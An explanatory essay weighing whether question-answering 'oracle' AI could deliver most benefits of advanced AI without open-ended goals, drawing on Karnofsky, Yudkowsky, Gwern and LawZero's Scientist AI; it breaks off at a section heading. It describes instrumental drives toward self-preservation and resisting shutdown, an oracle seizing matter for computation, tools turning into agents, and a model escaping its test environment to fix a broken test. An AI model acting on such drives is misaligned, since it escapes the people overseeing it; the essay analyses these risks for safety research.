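# Can an AI that only answers questions be broadly useful without open-ended goals?

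## The claim and the four premises it rests on

An oracle AI is an AI that only answers questions. AI safety researchers have discussed the idea since the 2000s as a way to get the benefits of very capable AI without building a machine that pursues its own aims in the world.

The claim is that AI systems without open-ended goals could provide most of the benefits of advanced AI by answering questions. Suppose a drug laboratory has ten candidate compounds for a lung disease and enough money to test one. A chemist gives the system the early laboratory measurements and asks which compound to choose. The system returns each compound's probability of success, with some reasons. The chemist reads them and might distrust the top answer and pick the second, and colleagues then run the test. People do everything except the estimating. Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026) use nearly the same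 example in *The Scientist AI*, along with questions about whether a spacecraft will reach orbit and whether a policy will cut carbon emissions. They work at LawZero, a non-profit that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio founded to build AI of this kind.

Two quite different systems could return the same ten numbers, and the chemist could not tell them apart by reading the answer. One computes the numbers from the data and stops. The other picks whichever numbers will best advance a goal, such as getting more computing power for itself, and this time those happen to be the numbers the data give.

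### Oracles, tools and agents

*Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012) defines an oracle as an AI that "does not act in the world except by answering questions". This definition limits the system's outputs but doesn't specify what drives it. Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who suggested the name, also left this open in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. According to Grace's (2014) account of his chapter in *Superintelligence 15*, an oracle could be a mere tool or a rational agent that can act only through its answers. Even a pocket calculator is a very narrow oracle.

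The term "tool AI" comes from Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, who modeled the idea on Google Maps. The program considers several routes, scores each for distance and likely traffic, and displays the best. A user who dislikes the route can change a setting and get another. Karnofsky (2012), in the critique reposted as *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*, contrasted this with two descriptions of an oracle he had encountered. In one, people have locked a hostile AI in a box. In the other, designers have given an AI a utility function (a numerical score for outcomes) so carefully built that the AI "wishes" to answer helpfully. A tool in his sense has no motivation that people would need to contain or design. It works out which action would score best and shows the result, whereas an agent would carry out the action.

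An agent is a system that chooses actions because of the outcomes it expects from them. Bostrom's book describes two other types of system, both of which act: a "genie" carries out a high-level command and waits for the next, while a "sovereign" acts on its own to pursue objectives that may be long-range. A system can be both an oracle and an agent, because "oracle" describes its output channel and "agent" describes why it produces the outputs it does.

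Part of the disagreement has been about how to define AI. Karnofsky complained that Steve Omohundro's much-cited 2008 paper on the drives of AI systems included goals in its definition of artificial intelligence. *Oracle AI*, a wiki entry on the discussion forum LessWrong, classes a question-answering machine without goals as "by definition not an AI at all". Defining AI that way doesn't show whether such a machine could pick the right compound.

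The idea was already familiar by August 2008, when Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote *Dreams of Friendliness* in answer to people who kept reinventing it. He worked at the Singularity Institute, a group concerned with the risks of machines more intelligent than people. In 2012 Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom cautiously concluded that oracles are probably safer than unconfined general AIs. The same year, Karnofsky published a critique of the Institute, and one of his main objections was that it neglected tool AI. Yudkowsky answered in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* (2012). Bostrom's book followed in 2014. All of them were writing about machines that nobody could yet build. The argument came to apply to real systems with large language models, which learn to predict human-written text and can then answer questions on almost anything. AI companies soon began turning these models into agents. *Superintelligent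 Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, by Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), proposed a deliberately non-agentic alternative, the Scientist AI, which became LawZero's project. In July 2026, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, by Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, gave a formal safety argument for the Scientist AI's central component. By September, *AI Safety* (2026) was describing that component as part of a larger safety architecture, unlike the stand-alone oracle of 2008. Its role there is to supervise an agent by forecasting what a proposed action, such as deploying a software patch, would lead to.

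### What "narrow" can mean

A system that only answers questions sounds like "narrow AI", a term that can refer to three different properties. A chess engine is narrow in ability because it can only play chess, though it does so better than any person. A system can also have a narrow goal, such as answering this question from this data. Or it can have narrow means of acting, such as only being able to put text on a screen.

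In their 2025 paper, Bengio and colleagues suggest lowering risk by confining an AI's knowledge to one domain, reducing the scope of its actions, or limiting it to planning over a short horizon. Any of these restrictions can be present without the others. For example, a text-only system has limited actions but might know every science and have a goal that would take centuries to complete. Limiting actions also protects less than it appears to, because an AI sealed inside a test computer can still affect the world through the people who read its output, and the head of an organisation could today do the whole job remotely.

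A broadly useful system cannot rely on narrow ability as its main safeguard. A system that knew only about lung disease might be perfectly safe, but it would help only with lung disease. The proposal therefore needs a system with wide ability and a narrow goal, with narrow means as a second safeguard.

### Three components of agency

LawZero's researchers break agency into three components, each a matter of degree. Affordances are the actions open to a system. Intelligence is the ability to acquire knowledge and reason with it. Goal-directedness is the capacity to hold preferences about the environment and to favour behaviour that serves them. Under the test Fornasiere and colleagues give, a goal-directed system breaks a symmetry by preferring one outcome to another, all else being equal. They give the example of a classifier, a program that sorts inputs into classes. It has no such preference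 if its training rewards it only for assigning high probability to what turns out to be true, but it does have one if its designers count errors on one class double.

| System | Affordances | Goal-directedness | Intelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Switches one heater | Slight: one temperature over others | Next to none |
| Chess engine | Makes moves on a board | Clear: winning over losing | High, in one game |
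| Route planner | Displays a map | Very little: ranks routes by the user's criteria | Good, on roads only |
| Pretrained language model | Produces text | Very little as a predictor, but easy to add | Broad |
| Coding agent of 2026 | Edits files, runs programs, often reaches the internet | Strong: keeps working towards a finished task | Broad and high |

The chess engine and the language model are Fornasiere and colleagues' own examples; the other three rows apply their definitions. The route planner is the least obvious case because it searches hard for the best route, which looks like pursuing a goal, but nothing in the calculation depends on whether anybody drives the route. A pretrained language model (one trained only to predict text) is a similar but less secure case. If its prompt contains a goal, it will write what a person with that goal would probably have written. With some code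 to carry out what it writes, the result behaves like an agent.

Bengio and colleagues wrote in 2025 that dangerous loss of control requires all three components, so eliminating any one would deal with most kinds of it. The 2026 overview makes a weaker claim, that removing one component would "substantially" reduce the associated risks. The weaker claim fits the table better, because a component that comes in degrees can seldom be reduced to zero. LawZero accordingly plans to restrict two of the components, affordances and goal-directedness, and to let intelligence grow.

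### Open-ended and bounded goals

Goal-directedness by itself is a poor guide to danger. A chess engine is clearly goal-directed and plays far better than any human, yet nobody worries about it. The kind of goal matters more. To tell goals apart, it helps to ask whether a system that has finished its work could further its goal if it were given another year and a thousand times the computing power.

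The goal of winning a single chess game is bounded. More computing power might improve an engine's moves during play, but after checkmate nothing is left to improve. The goal of becoming the strongest chess player possible is open-ended, because more power and more time always serve it. Laboratory goals differ in the same way. The task of estimating from a set of measurements how likely a compound is to work ends when the system produces the estimate, while the task of reducing suffering from lung disease as far as possible does not end, however well the system does.

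A properly bounded goal must itself limit scope and effort as well as time. Switching a system off every evening limits when it runs but doesn't change its goal. Adding a deadline to the goal limits only time. If a system is told to earn as much as it can by Friday, running past Friday wouldn't help it meet that goal, but extra computing power and other people's money could still help it earn more before then.

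Answering the chemist's question accurately can be a bounded or an open-ended goal, depending on what the system counts as finished. With a fixed set of data and a fixed amount of calculation, the task is bounded. If the goal is an answer as accurate as possible, more data or a bigger computer would nearly always help. *Oracle AI* describes an extreme case, in which an oracle turns all the matter outside its box into computing hardware to answer a question better.

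The distinction matters because of instrumental subgoals, which are worth pursuing because they help with almost any goal. A system that aims to reduce lung disease as far as possible would achieve less if someone switched it off, so it has a reason to prevent this, even though nobody gave it a wish to survive. It would also benefit from more computing power and from control over laboratories and budgets. The same reasoning applies if the goal concerns chess or profit, which is why Omohundro and Bostrom expected capable agents to develop such subgoals almost regardless of their final goals. Bengio and colleagues list self-preservation, self-improvement, and knowledge and control of the environment, including people. A bounded goal removes most of the incentive to pursue these subgoals. A system that aims only to produce an estimate gains nothing from staying on after delivering it. Some incentive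 remains while the system is working, since an interruption would prevent it from answering.

### The four premises

With these terms fixed, the argument for broadly useful AI without open-ended goals needs four premises:

- P1: People can get most of what they want from AI by asking questions and acting on the answers themselves.
- P2: Answering accurately, even when the questions are very hard, needs no open-ended goal.
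- P3: Developers can in fact train a system that has no such goal.
- P4: The restriction to answering survives use and growth in ability.

Each premise could fail separately, with different consequences. If P1 is false, an oracle may be safe but leave most of the demand for AI unmet. If P2 is false, any oracle good enough to be worth having contains a dangerous agent. P3 might be false even if P2 is true, because an oracle without open-ended goals could be possible in principle even if no known training method reliably produces one. If only P4 is false, the oracle is safe and useful until someone connects it to another system.

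P2 is also a weaker claim than its best-known defenders make. Karnofsky held that a tool has no goals at all, and LawZero aims for a predictor that also has none. The argument requires only that any goals an answerer has are bounded.

Karnofsky based P1 on ordinary software, practically all of which, he thought, can run as a tool. Even Watson, the IBM program that played the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, could have displayed its candidate answers with a score for each and let a person give the answer. Yudkowsky replied that most code acts without human approval. Computers reallocate memory without a pop-up, cars adjust their own fuel mix, and trading programs place orders within microseconds, because human advice usually isn't worth the trouble of getting it. These examples do count against P1, but they give little reason to think we need dangerous agents, since a fuel controller acts without permission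 and has no open-ended goal. Gwern, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, goes further on economics, arguing that AIs that only advise people will be less efficient and less valuable than AIs that act.

Gwern, a pseudonymous essayist, also disputes P2. He expects tool AIs to be less intelligent than agents because, he argues, all problems are reinforcement-learning problems, in which a system learns by trial and reward which actions work best. Yudkowsky objected in 2008 that an AI "needs goals in order to decide how to think", since it has to plan what to learn and find the right answer among a vast number of wrong ones. This counts against an answerer with no goals at all, but to count against P2 it would have to show that those goals are open-ended. Karnofsky, by contrast, thought that intelligence consists of considering possible actions and scoring them, and that a programmer can separate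 these steps from carrying out any of the actions, though he was not highly confident of this. LawZero's researchers give the example of a simulator built on the laws of physics, which makes predictions without having any preferences.

The sharpest denial of P3 comes from *Aren't AIs just tools?*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, a companion to a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. It argues that engineers cannot make AIs docile tools just by wishing for it, and that training for effectiveness tends to make a system more driven. One of its examples is OpenAI's o1 model, which got out of its test environment to fix a broken test. Such cases are evidence about systems that developers rewarded for completing tasks. LawZero proposes instead to train models with no signal that depends on what their answers cause once people use them. In July 2026 this was still a design with a conditional proof.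 One essential step is to convert ordinary text into records of who claimed what, and Bengio and colleagues give a list of requirements for it but no finished algorithm.

P4 is the most doubted premise, and even defenders of oracles partly doubt it. Bengio and colleagues describe how a user could turn the system they propose into an agent by repeatedly asking what an agent would do to reach a goal, carrying out the answers, and feeding back the results. *Tools want to become agents* adds that the user need not intend this, because when a tool looks for the best plan within its controller's resources, the most effective resource may be the AI itself, and the best plan may be to set it to work as an agent. Customers also want agents, which creates commercial pressure to build them, and I. J. Good argued long ago that machines able to design better machines would set off an intelligence explosion.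 Karnofsky thought in 2012 that a tool could go through a fixed number of rounds of self-improvement and come out as a better tool. He thought security measures were the way to stop people who would build agents anyway to win a race, which makes P4 partly a premise about institutions. Bengio and colleagues accept this for the Scientist AI, and call for legislation and international treaties alongside its technical safeguards.

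## How much useful work can be done by answers alone

According to P1, people can get most of what they want from AI by asking questions and acting on the answers themselves. Much work fits this arrangement because most intellectual jobs produce something that another person can read and use. A farmer can cover a crop after reading a frost forecast, a doctor can treat a patient based on a diagnosis, and builders can carry out an engineer's design. A plan answers the question of what to do and in what order. A mathematical proof barely needs carrying out, since other mathematicians only have to read it and use the theorem.

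In *GPT as an “Intelligence Forklift”* (2023), the computer scientist Boaz Barak notes that a language model such as GPT mostly learns one task, continuing a text from its beginning, and that many general problems are special cases of this task. If the model also takes in images and other data, the task covers essentially any problem that people can pose and answer in digital form. In Barak's example, a model that was given all of the past year's physics papers and could predict the next one really well would be doing physics.

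Even when a task can be phrased as a question, the answer may provide little of the task's value. For example, perfect instructions for tying shoelaces are of very little use to someone who wants their shoes tied.

### Karnofsky's case from Google Maps

Karnofsky's example of Google Maps suggests that answers usually provide nearly all of the value. In a passage that Gwern quotes, a tool and an agent both first calculate which action would score best. The tool then explains the calculation to the user, including what would probably happen along the way and which other actions scored well.

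A map app and a self-driving car both have to calculate the fastest route, and all the difficult thinking goes into that calculation. A better model of rush-hour traffic improves both equally. The map's user still has to drive, but most adults can do that, whereas hardly anyone could work out unaided which of forty routes will be fastest at five o'clock. The map also has an advantage, because drivers often have reasons for choosing a route that they never told the program. Someone who wants to pass a friend's house can pick a slower route from the display, while a self-driving car would need to know about the friend beforehand. If hard problems in medicine and engineering are like route-finding, where finding the answer is harder than acting on it, a tool that only answers questions would provide most of an agent's value and leave every action to people.

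Karnofsky also wrote the idea out as a short program that goes through all possible actions, predicts the outcome of each and reports the best. In *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’*, Yudkowsky objected that not even Google Maps checks all possible routes, and that for hard problems no program could come close to checking every possibility. This objection matters a great deal for how a system finds its answers, but it doesn't affect Karnofsky's point that finding an action and carrying it out are separate jobs. For P1, the more pressing issue is what is lost when a person does the second job.

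### Speed and volume

Suppose an office task takes 400 steps and an AI needs 5 seconds for each. (All the numbers here are invented.) An AI working as an agent finishes in 2,000 seconds, or about 33 minutes. Under an answer-only rule, a person has to read each answer, carry it out and type in the result. If that adds 2 minutes per step, each step takes 125 seconds and the whole task takes nearly 14 hours, which is 25 times as long.

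| Arrangement (invented numbers) | AI needs 5 seconds a step | AI needs half a second a step |
|---|---|---|
| Agent works alone | 33 minutes | 3 minutes |
| Person handles each of 400 steps, 2 minutes each | 13 hours 53 minutes | 13 hours 23 minutes |
| Person handles 20 batches of 20 steps, 10 minutes a batch | 3 hours 53 minutes | 3 hours 23 minutes |

The right-hand column is worse for tools, because making the AI ten times faster saves the agent 90% of its time but saves the person with the tool less than 4%. This is an instance of Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering. If people take up a share *h* of the original time and the machine's part becomes *s* times faster, the whole task speeds up by a factor of 1 / (*h* + (1 − *h*)/*s*). This factor never exceeds 1/*h*, however large *s* gets. Here people take 96% of the time, so even an infinitely fast AI would speed up the task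 by only about 4%.

Gwern bases his economic argument on Amdahl's law. If a person accounts for half of the delay in a high-frequency trading system, speeding up the rest can never make the system more than twice as fast, a limit that would cripple the firm. Keeping people involved also holds the system back more as AI improves, because their share of the total time grows. At some point a firm gains by replacing the person with an AI that is worse in many respects but much faster or cheaper.

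Handling steps in batches recovers much of the loss, as the last row of the table shows, but only works if the AI can decide on step 12 before anyone has seen the result of step 11. This is often possible when planning a building but seldom when fixing a computer fault.

For other work, the delay hardly matters. The chemist who asks which of ten compounds to test might spend an hour reading the answer, but the test takes months whether a person or an agent ordered it. Here *h* is large too, but the hours go into the chemistry, which an agent wouldn't speed up. The useful comparison is between the time people spend handling answers and the time the task would take without that handling.

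Even where speed isn't a problem, the number of decisions is, because many aren't worth the attention they would need. Yudkowsky made this point about memory allocation and engine control. He added that factory robots do the work themselves, rather than being bracelets that blink to suggest each movement to a worker. He argued that programmers keep people involved mostly where a machine can't yet do what a person does. Software that consults people seems typical only because it is the software people see.

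His examples have limited bearing on P1, however, because an answer can itself be a program. An oracle could design a fuel controller, engineers could test it, and the controller would then make adjustments without any AI involved. This works for decisions that follow a fixed rule, but not for a million small decisions that each need fresh judgment, such as replies to customers' letters.

Some intellectual projects now involve more work than anyone could follow. The Hindustan Times, in *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*, relays Anthropic's account of an engineer who asked Claude Fable 5.2 to design a prototype operating system. The model coordinated more than 1,000 subagents (copies working on parts of the job) around the clock for eight days, and the result starts up on a laptop. If 1,000 subagents had all worked throughout, a person who spent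 one minute reading each hour of their work would have needed 3,200 hours, or about a year and a half of full-time employment. However, a person could check whether the laptop started without reading all of that work.

### Answers nobody can check

Putting a person in charge of every action adds safety and value only if that person can tell a good answer from a bad one. Some answers are hard to find but easy to check. Yudkowsky says it took about thirty years of research to produce a program that solves any position of the Rubik's Cube in at most 20 moves. Anyone can check one of its solutions by turning the cube. Similarly, a small program can verify each line of a proof written in a formal language.

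Other answers give the reader no way to judge them. If someone asks Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, why a pawn has to move, the full reason is a tree of billions of possible continuations. In Yudkowsky's other example, an oracle names a DNA sequence and claims that the resulting protein cures cancer, but no person can verify how the protein will fold. He imagines the designers then requiring plans to be understandable, and warns that this creates a new problem because a system might pursue an understandable plan in ways they didn't intend.

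For P1, the protein is an easier case than it looks. A laboratory can make the protein and test it on cells, then on animals, then on patients. Drug developers do this with every candidate, including those that chemists thought of themselves, so distrusting the oracle adds little work. A thirty-year economic plan is a harder case, because the country will have already followed the advice before anyone can see whether it was good.

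Checking also gets harder as answers improve, because people stop looking closely. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 AI models on 544 prompts that people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture without steam rising from them. The prompts came in families of four close variants. The five best models got 96% to 98% right on a single try, but averaged only 85.8% when the researchers required consistent success across repeated attempts and variants. At a 3% error rate, about 12 of the 400 steps in the invented office task would be wrong. The person who spends two minutes checking each step might catch them, but someone who has just approved fifty correct steps is unlikely to read the next one closely.

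Gwern expects the human contribution to shrink until it turns negative. His best example is advanced chess, in which people play with the help of chess programs. In the late 1990s, grandmasters chose most moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later players, who were often not grandmasters, did well by picking among moves that several programs suggested. From around 2007, victories increasingly came from exploiting human mistakes, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square, and people now mainly prepare openings.

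Chess is an unusually bad case for human involvement, though, because the rules fix the goal completely and the program has all the information the player has. People add something to an answer when they have information or preferences that the system lacks. For example, a doctor who overrules a recommended treatment may know that the patient would rather keep working than live six months longer.

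### Questions that need an experiment

In one example from online discussions of oracles, a user gives the AI a copy of Wikipedia and asks it to describe a perfect battery in text. The AI replies that it can't work out everything about the world from an encyclopedia, and asks for laboratory equipment it can control. The user refuses but offers to do the experiments by hand. The AI sends a list of experiments, the user returns the results, and the AI sends another list.

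The story is about how this exchange might end in disaster, but it also shows how missing information limits an answer. An AI with a bounded goal would describe the best battery it could design from its data, rather than press for equipment. That battery might be no better than the one in the encyclopedia. To get a better one, people have to run the experiments, which takes longer than using an agent because of the time spent passing lists back and forth. With invented numbers again, if each of six rounds of experiments takes three weeks and each handover takes a day, the answer-only rule adds about a week to four months of work.

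The user may know some of the missing information but not have included it in the question. In another version of the story, the AI delivers a design that needs a trillion dollars of capital, rare-earth metals and a factory in orbit, because the user never mentioned cost. This is annoying but easy to fix, since the user can ask again with a budget.

The loss is far larger when experiments take seconds. Programmers try something, look at the error and try something else, hundreds of times a day. Anthropic measured the effect of such trials in its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, the report released with the model. It ran the same model with and without tools on three tests that involve images or documents. Without tools, the model had no limit on how long it could think but had to answer directly. With tools, it could also crop images and run code in a container, a separate computing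 environment that held the question's files.

| Test | What the model has to do | Without tools | With tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chartography | Read values off 100 specialised types of chart | 29.6% | 83.0% |
| BenchCAD | Write code that reproduces a machine part from pictures | 0.366 | 0.821 |
| GDP.pdf | Answer professional questions about long documents | 83.4% | 85.5% |

The BenchCAD score measures how much the reproduced shape overlaps with the original, with 1 as a perfect match. Tools more than doubled the scores on charts and machine parts, and on both tests the model could reach higher scores at the same or lower cost. Tools made little difference on long documents, where the information was already in the text. The developer made these measurements itself, on one family of models, though an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, showed the same pattern on charts, rising from 17.0% to 75.0%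 with tools.

In all three tests the model's final product was still an answer, so the results don't show that agents are more useful than systems that only answer questions. Cropping a picture in a closed container changes nothing outside the container. An answer-only rule keeps these gains if it allows a system to calculate, draw and run code while working on a question, but a rule that forbids every intermediate action loses most of the gains on charts.

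Some tasks can't be done by answers alone, however broadly "answer" is defined. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 5 succeeded on 70.6% of the tasks in OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer with mouse and keyboard, with up to 500 actions for each task. This test has no answer-only version. The model could tell a person where to click, but at 2 minutes an action, a 500-action task would take more than 16 hours, and most people would rather work it out themselves.

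### What novices gained from answers in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of whether language models help untrained people acquire laboratory skills that could be misused. The models only gave answers, and participants had to do everything by hand. The 153 participants were mostly undergraduates and had hardly any laboratory experience. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they worked alone on five tasks that together model the steps of producing a virus from a known genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned 76 of them to use the internet without language models, and the other 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

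The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Four of the 77 people with language models did so (5.2%), against five of the 76 without (6.6%), a difference that could easily be due to chance. More of the language-model group succeeded at growing cells (68.8% against 55.3%), though the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. Among participants who attended nearly all the sessions, the gap was larger and statistically significant (79.7% against 62.5%). People with language models also finished this task about six days earlier.

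The null result is weak evidence that answers don't help. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without language models and 40% with them, but so few people succeeded that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks after the fact, they estimated that language models raise the chance of success on a typical task by a factor of 1.4, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62, which includes both a modest harm and a large benefit. People with language models also got further through the procedures, with higher completion rates at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked.

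Participants with access to the models got usable step-by-step instructions for growing cells. For assembling DNA, they needed the models to analyse sequences and recommend particular fragments, but the models frequently got these wrong and the novices couldn't tell. They submitted their first requests for materials sooner than the internet group, but the two groups asked for the right materials about equally often. People who used the models more did no better at growing cells, and 40% of the group never uploaded a picture to the model. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, which suggests that watching someone handle a flask teaches things that text doesn't.

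Hong and colleagues suggest that experts may gain more, because they know what to ask and can recognise a wrong reply. If so, we can learn little from the trial about the chemist with ten compounds, but a lot about people who need both the answer and the skill to use it. The trial also compared language models with the internet, which is already a huge store of answers, and had no group working with an agent. An agent unable to do physical work would have faced the same difficulty at the bench. The models date from mid-2025, so the wrong DNA sequences in particular may be a temporary problem. Hong and colleagues note that newer models built for biology make far fewer such errors.

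### Do agents win anyway?

Gwern would regard much of this as beside the point, because people don't want answers for their own sake. Nobody wants excellent advice on which share to hold for the next few microseconds, he writes; they want the money. They don't want directions from Google Maps either, but to be at their destination without having driven there. He concludes that buyers will systematically prefer agents unless the agents are considerably worse. He grants that regulation and fear of rare disasters may slow the change, but expects the pressure to persist. (He also argues that agents will be more intelligent, which is a separate claim about how systems find good answers.)

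This argument is convincing about demand, since most people would take the car that drives itself. But it compares tools with agents, whereas P1 is about how useful tools are. A hospital with an excellent diagnostic oracle gets most of the benefit even if a rival hospital saves another 10% on staff by using an agent. The rival's advantage might still push the oracle out of the market, but that would be a problem for P4.

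In a 2019 post, *In defense of Oracle (“Tool”) AI research*, AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes accepts that agents would do more than oracles and do it faster, but he still defends oracles. He assumes for the sake of argument that somebody has built a safe and capable oracle. If it isn't powerful enough, he says, people can ask it how to build a better one and make the changes themselves. He also argues that every safe design will have a more effective unsafe rival, so society will have to agree to stop somewhere. He considers oracles a good place to stop because they can already develop technology and help people think clearly, and because outside inspectors could verify a rule that advanced AI may only put pixels on a screen. A commenter objected that people can remain formally in charge without making much difference in practice.

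Byrnes had low confidence in the post when he wrote it, and in 2022 he added that it contains errors and no longer reflects his thinking. His arguments about inspection and agreement concern P4. On P1, he mostly asserts that oracles can deliver the main benefits, though he does answer the objection that the first oracle may be too weak by suggesting that we ask it for a better one.

Barak replies that developers use the vast majority of the computing power for a model like GPT to teach it to predict text, and only a little to turn it into an assistant or agent. He compares the predictor to a forklift, which would make him stronger than the champion strongwoman Olga Liashchuk. Either a person or an AI agent can use a static predictor's intelligence in the same way. Barak doesn't deny that people will build agents, but his claim implies that someone who only asks questions has access to nearly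 all the intelligence that an agent has.

Anthropic's scores support this for long documents, where the model did almost as well by answering directly, but count against it for charts, where the same model with the same training nearly tripled its score once it could work on the picture. Barak was also writing in 2023, and his estimate of where computing power goes would weaken if developers began using much more of it to train models to complete tasks.

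### Which work keeps its value

An answer-only rule limits an AI's usefulness least where there are few decisions and each matters a lot, and where the people who ask can judge the answer or would have tested it anyway. Choosing drug candidates fits this description very well, as do diagnosis, the design of bridges and machines, formal mathematics, legal research and most advice to governments, although advice on long-range policy is hard to check. In these fields, some people already advise while others act, and acting is slow for reasons unrelated to AI.

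An AI that only answers questions would lose little of its usefulness for software and data analysis if it were allowed to run code in a closed container and return the finished program, but it would lose most of that usefulness if a person had to run every test and copy back every error message.

Restricting an AI to answering questions limits its usefulness most in operations, such as trading, driving, running warehouses, defending networks during an attack, dealing with customers and operating other people's software. Fixed programs that the AI helped design can take over some of this work, but not the parts that need fresh judgment thousands of times a day. Novices who need practical skill as well as information also gain less than the quality of the answers would suggest.

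P1 is therefore roughly right about research and large decisions but wrong about routine work. Whether answers alone would provide "most" of the benefits of advanced AI depends on what people want from it. Someone who mainly wants new medicines, cheaper energy and better-informed governments could accept an answer-only rule with a modest delay, but a company that wants to automate its back office would have little use for an AI that only answers questions.

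## Whether hard questions need goal-directed thinking

P1 was about what people can do with answers. P2 is about what goes on inside the system that produces them. It holds that answering accurately, even when the questions are very hard, needs no open-ended goal. The usual argument against P2 starts from how anyone or anything finds a hard answer:

1. Hard answers aren't stored anywhere, so a system has to find them.
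2. To find them, it has to choose what to compute, recall and try next.
3. To choose well, it has to pick the steps most likely to lead to the answer.
4. A system that picks its steps for their expected results is an agent, at least over its own thinking.

P2 fails only if a system of this kind must also have an open-ended goal. Showing that requires a further step that isn't on the list, so such a system is less of a problem than it seems for a proposal meant to avoid agents.

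### Finding answers that nobody has stored

A Rubik's Cube has about 43 quintillion positions, so a computer that looked at a billion of them every second would need almost 1,400 years to go through them all. In *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’*, Yudkowsky explains that the puzzle is hard, despite its simple rules, because nobody has a perfect way to measure how far one position is from another. A computer can work out exactly what any series of turns does to the cube, but it can't tell for certain whether a turn has brought it closer to the solution. Researchers needed thirty years to produce a program that solves any position in 20 moves, and they spent the first 15 proving that some position needs that many. When Yudkowsky wrote in 2012, they still couldn't compute the shortest solution for every position.

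He concludes that to improve on this work, an oracle would have to do original computer science and write its own code. People can't find 20-move solutions with innate planning ability alone either. They succeeded by studying the puzzle's structure, inventing a better search method and running it on a machine. A strong answerer would therefore have to choose how to search as well as which moves to make.

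Route planning has the same structure on a small scale. A standard method, A*, keeps a list of partial routes and always extends the one with the lowest value of *g* + *h*, where *g* is the distance so far and *h* is an estimate of the distance left. If *h* never overestimates, A* finds the shortest route. Multiplying *h* by a weight greater than 1 usually speeds up the search because far fewer routes are examined. With a weight of 1.5, the route it returns is at most 50% longer than the shortest.

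A map app chooses what to compute next based on the results it predicts. If that makes it an agent in how it directs its own computation, then some harmless programs are agents in this sense.

### Gwern's argument from intelligence

Gwern argues more generally that freedom to choose makes any system better at working things out. He notes that a neural network answering a question can choose which parts of the input to focus on and how long to keep computing. During training, an algorithm can choose the examples that will teach the network most, and before training, another can choose the network's structure. A system in contact with the world can also choose which experiment to run next.

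Some of his examples come from statistics. A trial that checks its results as they come in can often stop after a fraction of the observations a fixed-size trial would need. An experiment that shifts its effort towards the quantities that turn out to be hard to estimate can gain 50% or more over one that divides its effort evenly. In queueing, if each new customer joins the shorter of two randomly picked queues instead of one random queue, the longest expected delay falls sharply, but a third or fourth option adds little.

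Gwern also gives what he calls a trivial proof that agents are at least as intelligent as tools. An agent can choose to only communicate, which turns it into a tool. The best agent therefore can't do worse than the best tool, and it does better wherever actions help. He notes that this assumes the agent has enough data to learn when to stop acting.

The proof works on that assumption, but it has no bearing on how far a system's goals extend. A network that decides where to look in a picture counts as acting in Gwern's sense, and a system could make all the internal choices on his list while aiming only to answer one question.

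Experiments are a harder case because they take place outside the system. Fornasiere and colleagues say that if two theories fit all past observations equally well, their Scientist AI would average over both instead of looking for an experiment to distinguish them. A rival system that ran the experiment would soon have evidence that the Scientist AI lacked. But people can still ask which experiment to run, and a system can answer without having any goal about whether they run it.

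Suppose two theories, A and B, are equally likely. (These numbers are invented.) One experiment would give a positive result with probability 0.9 if A is true and 0.2 if B is true. For another experiment, the probabilities are 0.6 and 0.5. The overall chance of a positive result is 0.55 in both cases. The information that each experiment should provide about the theories is

*I* = *H*(0.55) − ½[*H*(*p*A) + *H*(*p*B)]

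where *p*A and *p*B are the two probabilities and *H*(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*) measures how uncertain a yes-or-no result is. This comes to 0.40 bits for the first experiment and less than 0.01 bits for the second, so the first is far better. The choice of experiment is itself a question that an oracle can answer, leaving people to run it.

### Thinking hard without wanting anything afterwards

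A theorem prover is a program that looks for proofs in a formal language. Given a conjecture and an hour of computing time, it might score thousands of possible next steps by how likely each is to lead to a proof, abandon those that fail and return to earlier ones. Once it has found a proof, more computing power would not help it.

More computing power would still help the prover while it searches for a proof, but the prover doesn't try to get more, for example by taking over another computer, because its only possible moves are steps in a proof. Similarly, a chess engine plans around the moves its opponent might make but has no representation of the plug that powers its computer.

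A theorem prover or chess engine has no information about computers, plugs or people, which helps keep its search harmless. A broadly useful answerer needs that information to answer questions about them. The prover and the chess engine are good evidence that intense search doesn't by itself create an open-ended goal, but much weaker evidence that it stays harmless in a system that understands its own situation.

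For a system like that, a lot depends on how it scores its own thoughts. It could score a thought by whether its content helps answer the question, given the data and computing time set aside for it, or by whether acting on the thought would make an accurate answer more likely by any means. For example, the system might generate the sentence "a second server would finish this in half the time" halfway through a long calculation. This sentence is worthless under the first method because it contains no information about the question, but it may be the most valuable thought available under the second.

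Sceptics doubt that training can separate these two ways of scoring. To answer hard questions, a system has to notice gaps in its knowledge and work out how to fill them. This seems very close to noticing that it could fill them faster with more computing power, and it isn't obvious how to train a system to do one without the other. Gwern similarly worries that a capable tool would contain planning processes of its own, which might discover dangerous subgoals while planning how to plan, and then pursue them.

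I think these are mainly objections to P3, since they concern whether developers can get the scoring they want. To count against P2, they would have to show that a system needs to consider every possible route to answer well. A limit on computing does rule out some answers, but the people asking can raise it when they think an answer is worth the extra computing, so the system doesn't need to pursue more computing itself.

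### Soares on long tasks and wanting

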